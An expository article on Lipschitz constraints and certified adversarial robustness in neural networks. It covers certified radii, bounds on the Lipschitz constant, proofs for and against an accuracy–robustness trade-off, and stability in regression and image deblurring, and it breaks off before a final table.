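# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in networks with Lipschitz or stability constraints

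## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the Lipschitz certificate

A neural network that classifies images takes an image as a list of numbers, gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can often alter the prediction. One remedy, called a Lipschitz constraint, is to limit how fast the scores can change as the image changes. This gives a proof for each image that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. But networks trained under such a constraint usually classify fewer ordinary images correctly than networks trained without one. Discussing how large this gap is, what causes it and whether it is avoidable requires a few definitions.

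### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a wrong prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such perturbations for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Computing them takes little work, but random noise of the same size seldom has the same effect, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Ordinary testing on noisy images will therefore not reveal them.

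A perturbation size ε means little unless the norm is also given, because the two common norms can differ greatly. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. Shifting every number by one brightness level gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1/255 and ℓ2 size √3072/255, about 0.22. Shifting a single number by 55 levels gives almost the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size 55 times as large.

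An ordinary network can fail badly under attack. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a baseline trained on CIFAR-10 using a standard ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The baseline labelled 92.95% of the test images correctly, but only 0.28% after a strong battery of attacks with ℓ2 perturbations of size at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of size 0.5 changes each pixel's colour values by little more than two brightness levels.

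### Four kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly (the remaining share is its nominal error, η). Robust accuracy at ε is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy never increases as ε grows.

Robust accuracy is what one would like to know, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks. Papers report two substitutes. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly after a given attack. An attack may miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so attacked accuracy is never less than robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which someone has also proved that the prediction is stable up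 to ε. A method of proof may fail on an input that is in fact robust, so CRA is never more than robust accuracy. Hence, at any one ε and in any one norm,

CRA ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The ordering assumes that both accuracies are for the same ε, which matters when reading tables of results. One of the constrained networks that Chiron and colleagues trained has a CRA of 62.12% at ε = 36/255 (about 0.14) and an attacked accuracy of 51.80% at ε = 0.5. The higher CRA doesn't violate the ordering because the two values of ε differ.

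A better attack can lower a network's attacked accuracy even if the network has not changed, whereas a sound proof remains valid against any later attack. Brau and colleagues describe a field in which better attacks have lowered the attacked accuracy of one defence after another.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network gives to the input x. The Lipschitz constant L of the network is the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs, that is, the smallest number for which

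‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

A network with L ≤ 1 never increases the distance between two points, and is called 1-Lipschitz or non-expansive. The condition applies to the network's scores rather than its predicted class. The predicted class jumps at the boundary between two classes, so any classifier that ever changes its prediction would violate the condition.

The other ingredient is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Suppose the network labels x correctly with margin m, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The list of scores then moves by some vector v whose ℓ2 length is at most L‖δ‖₂. For a rival class to catch up, the gap between the correct score and the rival's score has to shrink by at least m. How much can the gap shrink when v has limited length? The worst case is the one in which v spends its whole length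 on these two scores and splits it evenly, pushing the correct score down by ‖v‖₂/√2 and the rival up by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2‖v‖₂, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. So the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Once L is known, computing a certificate takes one evaluation of the network, because the formula uses only L and the scores.

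Some texts give the smaller radius m/(2L). *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025), a chapter for students, derives it more simply. If the perturbation is smaller than m/(2L), no single score can move by as much as m/2, so the top score stays above the midpoint between the original top two scores and every other score stays below it. This argument is valid, but it allows for two scores moving by the full L‖δ‖₂ at once. That is impossible in ℓ2, because v, the change in the scores, would then be at least √2 times longer than the Lipschitz bound permits. The resulting radius is therefore about 29% shorter than necessary. In ℓ∞ both scores can move by the full amount, so the factor 2 is correct there. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general rule that the factor for the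 ℓp norm is 2^(1−1/p), provided that L is measured in that same norm.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 1.2 for the correct class and 0.7 for the runner-up. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or 0.354. Papers on ℓ2 certificates for small images usually report CRA at three radii: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This image is therefore certified at the first two radii but not the third. The weaker formula would give a radius of 0.25 for the same network, so the image would be certified only at 36/255. Perturbations at all three radii are small; the largest, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each pixel value by about two brightness levels.

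A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies x, the gap between its two highest scores still gives a radius by the same formula, and the network makes the same wrong prediction everywhere within that radius. For example, a classifier that returns "cat" for every image is stable at every radius, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. CRA therefore counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, which gives the constant classifier a CRA of 10% at every ε. Computing CRA requires a test set with known labels. A network in use can still supply a radius for a new image, but that radius doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

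Brau and colleagues also stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. Adversarial training, or training on inputs that an attack has perturbed, can make a network hard to fool without providing any proof of robustness. A linear classifier always permits an exact proof, but if its margins are tiny, so are its certified radii.

### Bounding the constant of a whole network

All of this presupposes that one knows L, or at least some number that L cannot exceed. Computing L exactly for a deep network is again NP-hard. What one can do cheaply is to bound it layer by layer. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, then the two in succession stretch them by at most L₁·L₂, and so on through the network:

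L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. For ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant is 1. Power iteration, the usual method for computing the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early may give too small an L and certified radii that are too large.

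The product bound is valid for every network but nearly useless for an ordinary trained one. A two-layer example shows why. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product bound is 4, but together the layers return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, as noted in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019). In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) identify another source of slack: the product bound assumes only that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz and ignores that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Each layer adds slack,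 and these errors multiply with depth.

For one modest network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 997.5, a tighter computed bound of 406.7, and a largest measured stretch over the data of 27.9. The gap is far larger for large networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured its steepest slope at 200,000 of the images. The product bound exceeded that slope by about 40 orders of magnitude.

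A measured slope is only a lower bound on L, which could be much higher. Khromov and Singh have some evidence that the slope near the data does not rise far above the measured values. When they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in a related network to search for steeper points, the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample the whole input region densely, the steepest slope was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389. Most of the gap is therefore very likely due to the bound being loose. These measurements still can't certify robustness, because a certificate needs a proven upper limit on the slope everywhere within the radius.

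A loose bound on the Lipschitz constant L can make certified radii much smaller than they need to be. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a median certified radius of 0.012, while the median size of the perturbations that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They estimated that the looseness of the bound on L contributed a factor of about 40, and everything else a factor of about 2.

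The tightest bound that Syed and Hu discuss comes from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, and takes too much computation for very large networks. Even a perfect bound would not make an ordinary network robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No method could certify that image at 36/255, because a perturbation about half that size changes the prediction. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

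Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. The prevailing approach was therefore to make the bound small during training, most often by building every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which keeps the product of the constants at most 1 too. Training of this kind also makes the bound much tighter. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same small network to have large margins relative to its bound, the looseness of the bound on L fell from a factor of about 40 to 1.4, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

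### A large margin and a small constant at once

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a large radius requires a large margin and a small L. These are hard to achieve together because a small L limits how large the margin can be. Rescaling all the scores does not change the radius, because it changes the margin and L by the same factor. Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant L can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its scores by L, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The choice of 1 is therefore a convention, and fixing it cannot by itself reduce accuracy.

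Any loss of clean accuracy must come from requiring usefully large margins while limiting the slope. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart and both are classified correctly. The difference between the two class scores has opposite signs at the two images and can change by at most √2·L·d between them, so the two margins can add up to at most √2·L·d. Where images of different classes lie close together, some margins must be small. Chiron and colleagues therefore describe a rigid L = 1 as an obstacle to the large margins that certification needs, and much recent work tries to get around it by adjusting the training loss through a temperature and an offset. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that when extremely large radii are required, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless.

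Their experiments gave an early indication of how much clean accuracy this training can lose. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 98.31%. Training for margins relative to the bound lowered this to 96.38% and gave a median certified radius of only 0.029. Another run raised the median radius above 0.08, still short of 36/255, but clean accuracy fell to 86%. That run also replaced some of the network's layers, so the demand for a larger radius may not explain the whole drop.

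## Proofs about classification: when the data force a trade-off

Clean accuracy also falls when researchers train a network to withstand attacks without limiting its Lipschitz constant. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training, 86.54% after adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and 79.57% after adversarial training against perturbations of up to 8/255. The loss could come from the training methods, in which case better ones might remove it, or from the data, in which case no method would help. There are proofs on both sides, and they do not contradict each other because the proofs of a trade-off assume classes that overlap or touch, while the proofs against it assume a gap between the classes.

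### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which robustness must reduce accuracy. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. It also has d weak features, which are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1 and mean μ in class +1 or −μ in class −1. With d = 10,000 and μ = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the class only about 51% of the time.

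The average of all 10,000 weak features, however, has a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%, the probability that a normal variable does not fall more than three standard deviations below its mean. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2μ = 0.06 towards the wrong class, the mean of the average moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 95%. Because that feature is always +1 or −1, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its sign, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 is also 95%.

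Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features can achieve both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. An input is a conflict if its strong feature points to one class while its weak features come from the distribution of the other. In unperturbed data, 5% of inputs are conflicts, and their weak features always come from the correct class. The attacker's shift turns the other 95%, whose strong feature is correct, into conflicts whose weak features point to the wrong class. The shifted weak features have exactly the distribution that the other class has naturally, so no classifier can tell an attacked conflict from a natural one.

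Suppose, then, that a classifier follows the strong feature in a share s of conflicts. To cover odd classifiers as well, suppose that it contradicts both kinds of feature in a share t of the inputs on which they agree. Its nominal error and its accuracy under this attack are

η = 0.05·s + 0.95·t

accuracy under attack = 0.95·s + 0.05·t.

Eliminating s from the two equations gives an accuracy under attack of 19η − 18t, which is at most 19η. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under this attack, so it is also at most 19η. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Above 95%, each additional point of clean accuracy lowers this bound by 19 points.

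This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so unlimited data would not help. Ordinary training also doesn't find the robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with a slightly larger μ of 4/√d, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks a large margin) has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training it adversarially gives 95% for both. They saw something similar in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that hardly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

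The trade-off in this example depends heavily on the norm. Shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a small change in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 length is 6, and an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 is enough to cancel the strong feature. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can move the average by at most ε standard deviations, so at ε just under 1 the averaging classifier keeps a robust accuracy of about 97.7%, against 95% for the strong feature. In ℓ2, the averaging classifier is therefore both more accurate and more robust. Most Lipschitz certificates for images are in ℓ2, so this example is less relevant to them than to adversarial training in ℓ∞.

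### What splitting the robust error proves

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approach the matter through a formula. Let the robust error be one minus the robust accuracy. Then

robust error = nominal error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently. The proof takes two lines. If an input counts towards the robust error, the classifier mislabels either the input itself or, having labelled the input correctly, some point near it. No input can fall under both descriptions, so the two shares add up.

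Zhang and colleagues show that the two terms can conflict by cutting the line from 0 to 1 into segments of length ε and giving neighbouring segments opposite classes. A classifier that follows the segments exactly has no nominal error, but every point lies within ε of a segment of the other class, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a nominal error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

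The conflict comes from the segments, not from the formula, which holds for every classifier on every dataset, including datasets on which both terms can be zero at once. If the boundary error is fixed, lowering the nominal error lowers the robust error by the same amount, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the robust error and base a training method, TRADES, on minimising that bound by gradient descent. The method weighs a term for accuracy against a term for stability. They prove the bound tight, but only in the sense that some distribution and some classifier come arbitrarily close to it, so the proof does not establish a trade-off for photographs.

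Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that the trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability. An input counts towards robust accuracy if the prediction is both correct and stable, so clean accuracy is part of robust accuracy and the two can hardly conflict. A constant classifier is perfectly stable, but training has to give up some of that stability to tell the classes apart. This description seems better, but it leaves open how much stability a network must give up, which depends on how far apart the classes are.

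### A gap between the classes

Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least c apart, in whatever norm one likes. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove that some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c then classifies every one of these inputs correctly and withstands any perturbation smaller than c/2. Their function is easy to picture. Over each input of class +1 stands a cone of height 1 that slopes down to zero at distance c/2, and under each input of class −1 hangs the same cone upside down. Write d₊(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input of class +1, and d₋(x) for the distance to the nearest input of class −1. The function is

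f(x) = max(0, 1 − 2d₊(x)/c) − max(0, 1 − 2d₋(x)/c),

and the classifier predicts the sign of f(x).

At most one of the two terms is positive at any point x. If both were, x would lie less than c/2 from an input of each class, and those two inputs would be less than c apart. Perturbing an input of class +1 by less than c/2 keeps d₊ below c/2, so the first term is positive, the second is zero and the prediction stays correct. The same argument holds for class −1.

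It remains to check the slope. When a point moves, its distance to a set of inputs changes by no more than the length of the move, so each term changes at a rate of at most 2/c. The only case that needs care is a move from a point x with a positive score to a point x′ with a negative one. Going from the class +1 input nearest x to x, then to x′, then to the class −1 input nearest x′ covers at least c in total, so d₊(x) + d₋(x′) ≥ c − ‖x − x′‖. Hence

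f(x) − f(x′) = 2 − (2/c)·(d₊(x) + d₋(x′)) ≤ (2/c)·‖x − x′‖,

which is the required bound.

The function's Lipschitz constant L certifies its robustness. When the sign of a single score f(x) decides the class, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L. Here L is 2/c and every input in the dataset has a score of +1 or −1, so each radius is c/2. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for every input, because the midpoint between two inputs of different classes exactly c apart can have only one label. On data with a gap between classes, then, limiting the Lipschitz constant to 2/c does not reduce accuracy at any ε below c/2.

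Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, extend the result to many classes, and from finite datasets to whole distributions. They give each class a score proportional to its distance from x and predict the class with the smallest score. They also measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, which the table shows beside the ε that researchers usually test. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from part of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes.

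| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

A classifier can withstand perturbations up to half the gap, which the last column lists. This value exceeds ε in every row, by a factor of about 1.5 for SVHN and more than 3 for the other datasets. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

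Huster and colleagues also measured ℓ2 distances and report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. If the other 5% are excluded, the cone construction certifies the rest up to a radius of 2.29. The largest of the usual CRA radii, 108/255, is less than a fifth of that.

### The largest certificates at full accuracy

Many functions besides the cones classify separated data correctly. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) identify the best one for certification, the signed distance function of the decision boundary. It assigns each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz because a step cannot change the distance to the boundary by more than the step's length.

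No 1-Lipschitz function with the same boundary can give a larger certificate than the signed distance function at any input. Any such function is zero on the boundary and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so its score at x is at most the distance from x to the boundary. The signed distance function reaches this limit everywhere, so its certificates are exact. An attacker who moves the certified distance straight towards the boundary reaches it.

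The argument so far applies to a fixed boundary. To maximise accuracy, a classifier must use the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input. If there is a gap between the classes, many boundaries make no errors. Béthune and colleagues use the one halfway between the classes, which is at least c/2 from every input. Moving it towards one class would enlarge some certificates and shrink others, so the halfway boundary maximises the smallest certificate but not every certificate.

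Certificates larger than these require mistakes, as a construction by Béthune and colleagues shows. It places 20 inputs of class +1 on a line at 0, 4, 8, ..., 76 and 20 inputs of class −1 at 3, 7, 11, ..., 79. The smallest distance between classes is 1. The signed distance to the halfway boundary classifies all 40 inputs correctly, with a certified radius of 1.5 for the two end inputs and 0.5 for the other 38. If the required radius is 1.2, a classifier that labels all 40 correctly must still switch class between 3 and 4, between 7 and 8, and so on, and each of these switches is within 1.2 of the inputs on both sides. Its CRA is therefore at most 5%, from the two end inputs, whereas a classifier that always predicts +1 has a CRA of 50%.

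One can go further and maximise the average certificate, counting it as negative for misclassified inputs. On this line, the largest average a 1-Lipschitz function can reach is 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the signed distance. To reach it, the score has to fall by 3 from each input of class +1 to the input of class −1 on its right, and it can rise by at most 1 before the next pair. The score therefore falls overall from left to right, and no threshold classifies more than 21 of the 40 inputs correctly. With more inputs, the error approaches 50%, even though the classes never overlap. Béthune and colleagues show that loss settings such as the temperature select among a range of compromises between this extreme and the signed distance.

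So a gap between the classes removes the trade-off only for perturbations up to half the gap's width. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report a result by Leino that below this limit, requiring an easily computed certificate adds no trade-off in principle. For any separated distribution, there is a function whose certified radius, computed from the margin and the global Lipschitz constant, equals the true distance to the boundary at every input. However, a piecewise-linear network needs more capacity to approximate this function than to form a robust boundary alone.

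### Ambiguous labels

All this assumes that each input has one correct label, which is not true in some datasets. Yang and colleagues found an SVHN image that occurs twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three Restricted ImageNet photographs that each occur once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. The distance between the classes is then zero, and every classifier gets one of the two copies wrong. But a few such images among tens of thousands are far too few to explain a loss of several points.

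A more serious possibility is that many images are ambiguous without having a duplicate. Careful people may disagree about how to label a blurred photograph, but the dataset records only one label for it, so measuring distances between images cannot reveal the disagreement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions. They reply that very close images of different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and that one should still expect high accuracy and robustness on those test sets.

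Mangal and colleagues object to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues on other grounds. Two identical inputs from it can belong to different classes. Also, once the attack has moved the weak features by 2μ, the other class is in fact more probable, so even someone who knew the distribution would change their answer. Mangal and colleagues think robustness is worth asking for only where the true label is stable under small perturbations. They accept that some trade-off is inherent when the classes are less than 2ε apart.

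For photographs, the true label does seem stable, because people hardly notice perturbations of the usual size. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this point, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. They argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, the best available networks may still owe part of their accuracy to such features and lose that part when robust training removes them. Their argument is now about what existing models rely on rather than what the data permit, so a measured gap between classes does not refute it.

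### Whether training can find the separating function

The cone function depends on knowing the label of every input in advance. Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly. At any point more than c/2 from every known input, its score is zero and it makes no prediction. A measured gap between classes therefore does not show that a function built this way will classify new inputs correctly.

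An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates this, although they ran it for another purpose. They replaced the labels with random ones and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125. They correctly concluded that real classes are better separated than random ones, but half of 0.125 is still twice the usual ε. A perfectly accurate and robust function therefore exists for the CIFAR-10 training images even with random labels, although a model trained on them could not predict the label of a new image better than chance.

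The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues passes the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs will differ greatly in at least one of these noisy features. A short calculation shows that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes will almost certainly exceed 4. Half of that is more than 30 times the ε of 0.06 that the attack needs. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this example are not separated, whereas those of real images are. They are right about the distribution, because normal variables are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. But a sample from it would still look well separated, and the ceiling of 19η would still hold on new inputs. Measured distances between images therefore cannot by themselves rule out a forced trade-off.

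Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin can be learned from finitely many examples, whatever the size of the network, but their bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. There are about 10^925 images of CIFAR-10 size in which each of the 3,072 numbers is either 0 or 1, and any two are at least 1 apart in ℓ2. By the cone construction, a 1-Lipschitz function can give these images any labels, each with a certified radius of 0.5. Limiting the slope and requiring a useful margin therefore rules out very little in such a large space, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are too few to determine the remaining labels. This is a worst case over all conceivable labellings. Real classes are far more regular, and experiments are needed to show how much that helps. Tsipras and colleagues also cite work by Schmidt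 and colleagues (2018) on a distribution where robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. A small training set forces a trade-off on such data, but with enough examples a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

Yang and colleagues have evidence that something like this happens on images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of the training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. To check that the architecture was not the obstacle, they also trained on the test images, and the network then labelled 100% of the test images correctly and 99.99% under attack. Training on test images is not a valid way to build a classifier, but the result shows that an ordinary network can represent a function that labels the test images correctly and resists this attack on nearly all of them.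 Training on the training images alone did not find such a function.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN it raised the clean accuracy of one robust training method from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training, and also raised accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 the gains were much smaller, and the best robustly trained network remained about 7 points below ordinary training. Yang and colleagues infer that the trade-off comes from current methods and is not inherent. The SVHN result partly supports them, since some of the lost accuracy was clearly recoverable. The remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is consistent with their explanation, but also with a trade-off forced by the distribution.

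None of these networks had a Lipschitz constraint, and the diagnosis may differ for networks that do. Huster and colleagues observed that networks trained for a small Lipschitz bound suffered much more from underfitting than from overfitting. Their certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and neither larger networks nor longer training helped much. The cone construction guarantees that a far better function exists for the training images, whatever distribution they came from. So neither overlapping classes nor a shortage of data can explain those early networks' weak certificates on the training images. Huster and colleagues attribute them to the method used to bound the Lipschitz constant, which excluded many functions that satisfy the constraint.

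## Why a guarantee needs a nominal error small relative to the perturbation

A classifier can meet any limit on its Lipschitz constant L by rescaling its scores, without changing the predicted class. Regression models cannot do this because they predict a quantity, and halving a predicted temperature, for example, makes it wrong. A limit on L therefore restricts a regression model's predictions, which makes regression the simplest setting for seeing how nominal error, stability and perturbation size depend on one another.

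### Two bounds for regression

Write g for the true function and f for the model, and let the nominal error η be the largest distance between f(x) and g(x) over the inputs of interest. An attacker adds a perturbation of size at most ε to x. The correct output is still g(x), as it would be if the perturbation were an error in a measuring instrument. The perturbation moves the model's output by at most Lε, and the output was at most η from the truth beforehand, so

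error under attack ≤ η + Lε.

The error under attack is at most η + Lε, where η is the nominal error, L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the size of the perturbation. A Lipschitz constraint limits only the second term. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, a model with η = 0.01 has an error under attack of at most 0.11. If η is 5, the bound is 5.1, and even reducing L to zero would lower it by only 2%.

The two terms are also linked. Suppose that x and x′ are a distance ε apart and that the true function changes by Kε between them. The model's outputs at x and x′ are each within η of the truth, so they must differ by at least Kε − 2η. They can differ by at most Lε. Hence

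L ≥ K − 2η/ε, or equivalently η ≥ (K − L)ε/2.

Forcing L below K therefore costs a nominal error of at least (K − L)ε/2. Take K = 10 and ε = 0.1, so that the two true outputs are 1 apart:

| Nominal error η | Smallest possible L | Guarantee η + Lε at that L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model in the last row can return the midpoint of the two true values for every input, which makes it stable for the same trivial reason as a constant classifier.

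The guarantee improves as the nominal error η grows because an attacker can turn x into x′, where an accurate model returns something close to g(x′), which is the wrong answer for x. The error is then at least Kε − η. The model gives the same output at x′ whether the true value is g(x) or g(x′), so no model can keep its worst error under attack below Kε/2. This assumes that the perturbation corrupts the input without changing the object it describes. If the object itself has changed, g(x′) is the correct answer.

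The lower bound on L depends on the size of η relative to ε. With K = 10, a nominal error of 0.05 forces L to be at least 9 at ε = 0.1, but does not restrict L at ε = 0.01. Before crediting a constraint with a model's stability, one should therefore check that η is well below Kε/2. Otherwise the model may be stable only because it is inaccurate. The bound holds for every function, so using a larger network does not avoid it, although a separate law relates a network's size to the smoothness it can reach.

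### Deblurring photographs

K is very large in image reconstruction. A reconstruction method estimates an image x from measurements y = Ax + e, where A is a known matrix that describes the camera or scanner and e is noise. In deblurring, A replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Two sharp images that differ only in fine detail can become almost identical after blurring, so the function that maps the blurred image back to the sharp one is very steep.

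*To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a Gaussian blur over 11 × 11 pixels. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels and its negative show how steep the true function is. They differ by the full brightness range at every pixel, but if the blur's weights add up to 1, both turn into an almost uniform grey, and the two greys differ by about 1/93,000 of that range. K is therefore about 93,000 for this pair. A model with a moderate L has to return nearly the same image for both greys, so it will be wrong by about half the contrast on at least one of them.

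To state the trade-off in general, Evangelista and colleagues define a stability constant C. It is the largest value of

(error with noise − η) / (length of the noise)

over all images and all noise of length at most ε. They call a method stable if C is below 1, so that noise adds less error than its own length. C never exceeds L. Their trade-off theorem states that

C ≥ (‖A†ẽ‖ − 2η) / ‖ẽ‖,

where ẽ is the difference between the noiseless measurements of two images and A†ẽ is the difference between the images themselves. This is the bound K − 2η/ε again, with the noise ẽ as the step from one input to the other. It is slightly stronger than before because it limits C and not only L.

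If any array of numbers counts as an image, the largest K is 1/σₙ. Here σₙ is the smallest singular value of A, which is the factor by which A shrinks the pattern it shrinks most. The method is then unstable for all noise levels ε above 2ησₙ/(1 − σₙ). With η = 1 and σₙ = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.002, and halving the nominal error halves it.

However, counting every array as an image is a strong assumption. Photographs rarely contain pixel-sized checkerboards, and a network needs a low error only on the pictures it will be given. The K that applies to photographs could be far below 93,000, but the theorem does not give its value.

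The experiments show how much of the conflict remains on photographs. Evangelista and colleagues cut 3,614 greyscale patches of 256 × 256 pixels from the GoPro photograph dataset and trained a U-Net, a common image-processing network, on 2,503 of them. For patches of this size, an ℓ2 distance of 1 corresponds to a typical difference of one brightness level (out of 255) per pixel.

When the network was trained on blurred images without noise, its largest error on any test image was 8.3. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, gave a stability constant of 36.7. This noise has a length of about 2.56, so the largest error rose to 8.3 + 36.7 × 2.56, or about 102. The team then put three steps of a classical iterative deblurring method in front of the network as a stabiliser. This nearly doubled the nominal error, to 16.2, but cut the stability constant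 to 0.16, so the largest error with noise was only about 16.6.

They also tested methods designed for noisy data. One network learned to recover the true images from blurred images with noise of standard deviation 0.025. Another learned to imitate Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that fits an image to the measurements while penalising large pixel values. The table gives each method's nominal error η and its stability constant C at the training noise. The last three columns give η plus C times the typical length of the noise, which is approximately the largest error on any test image.

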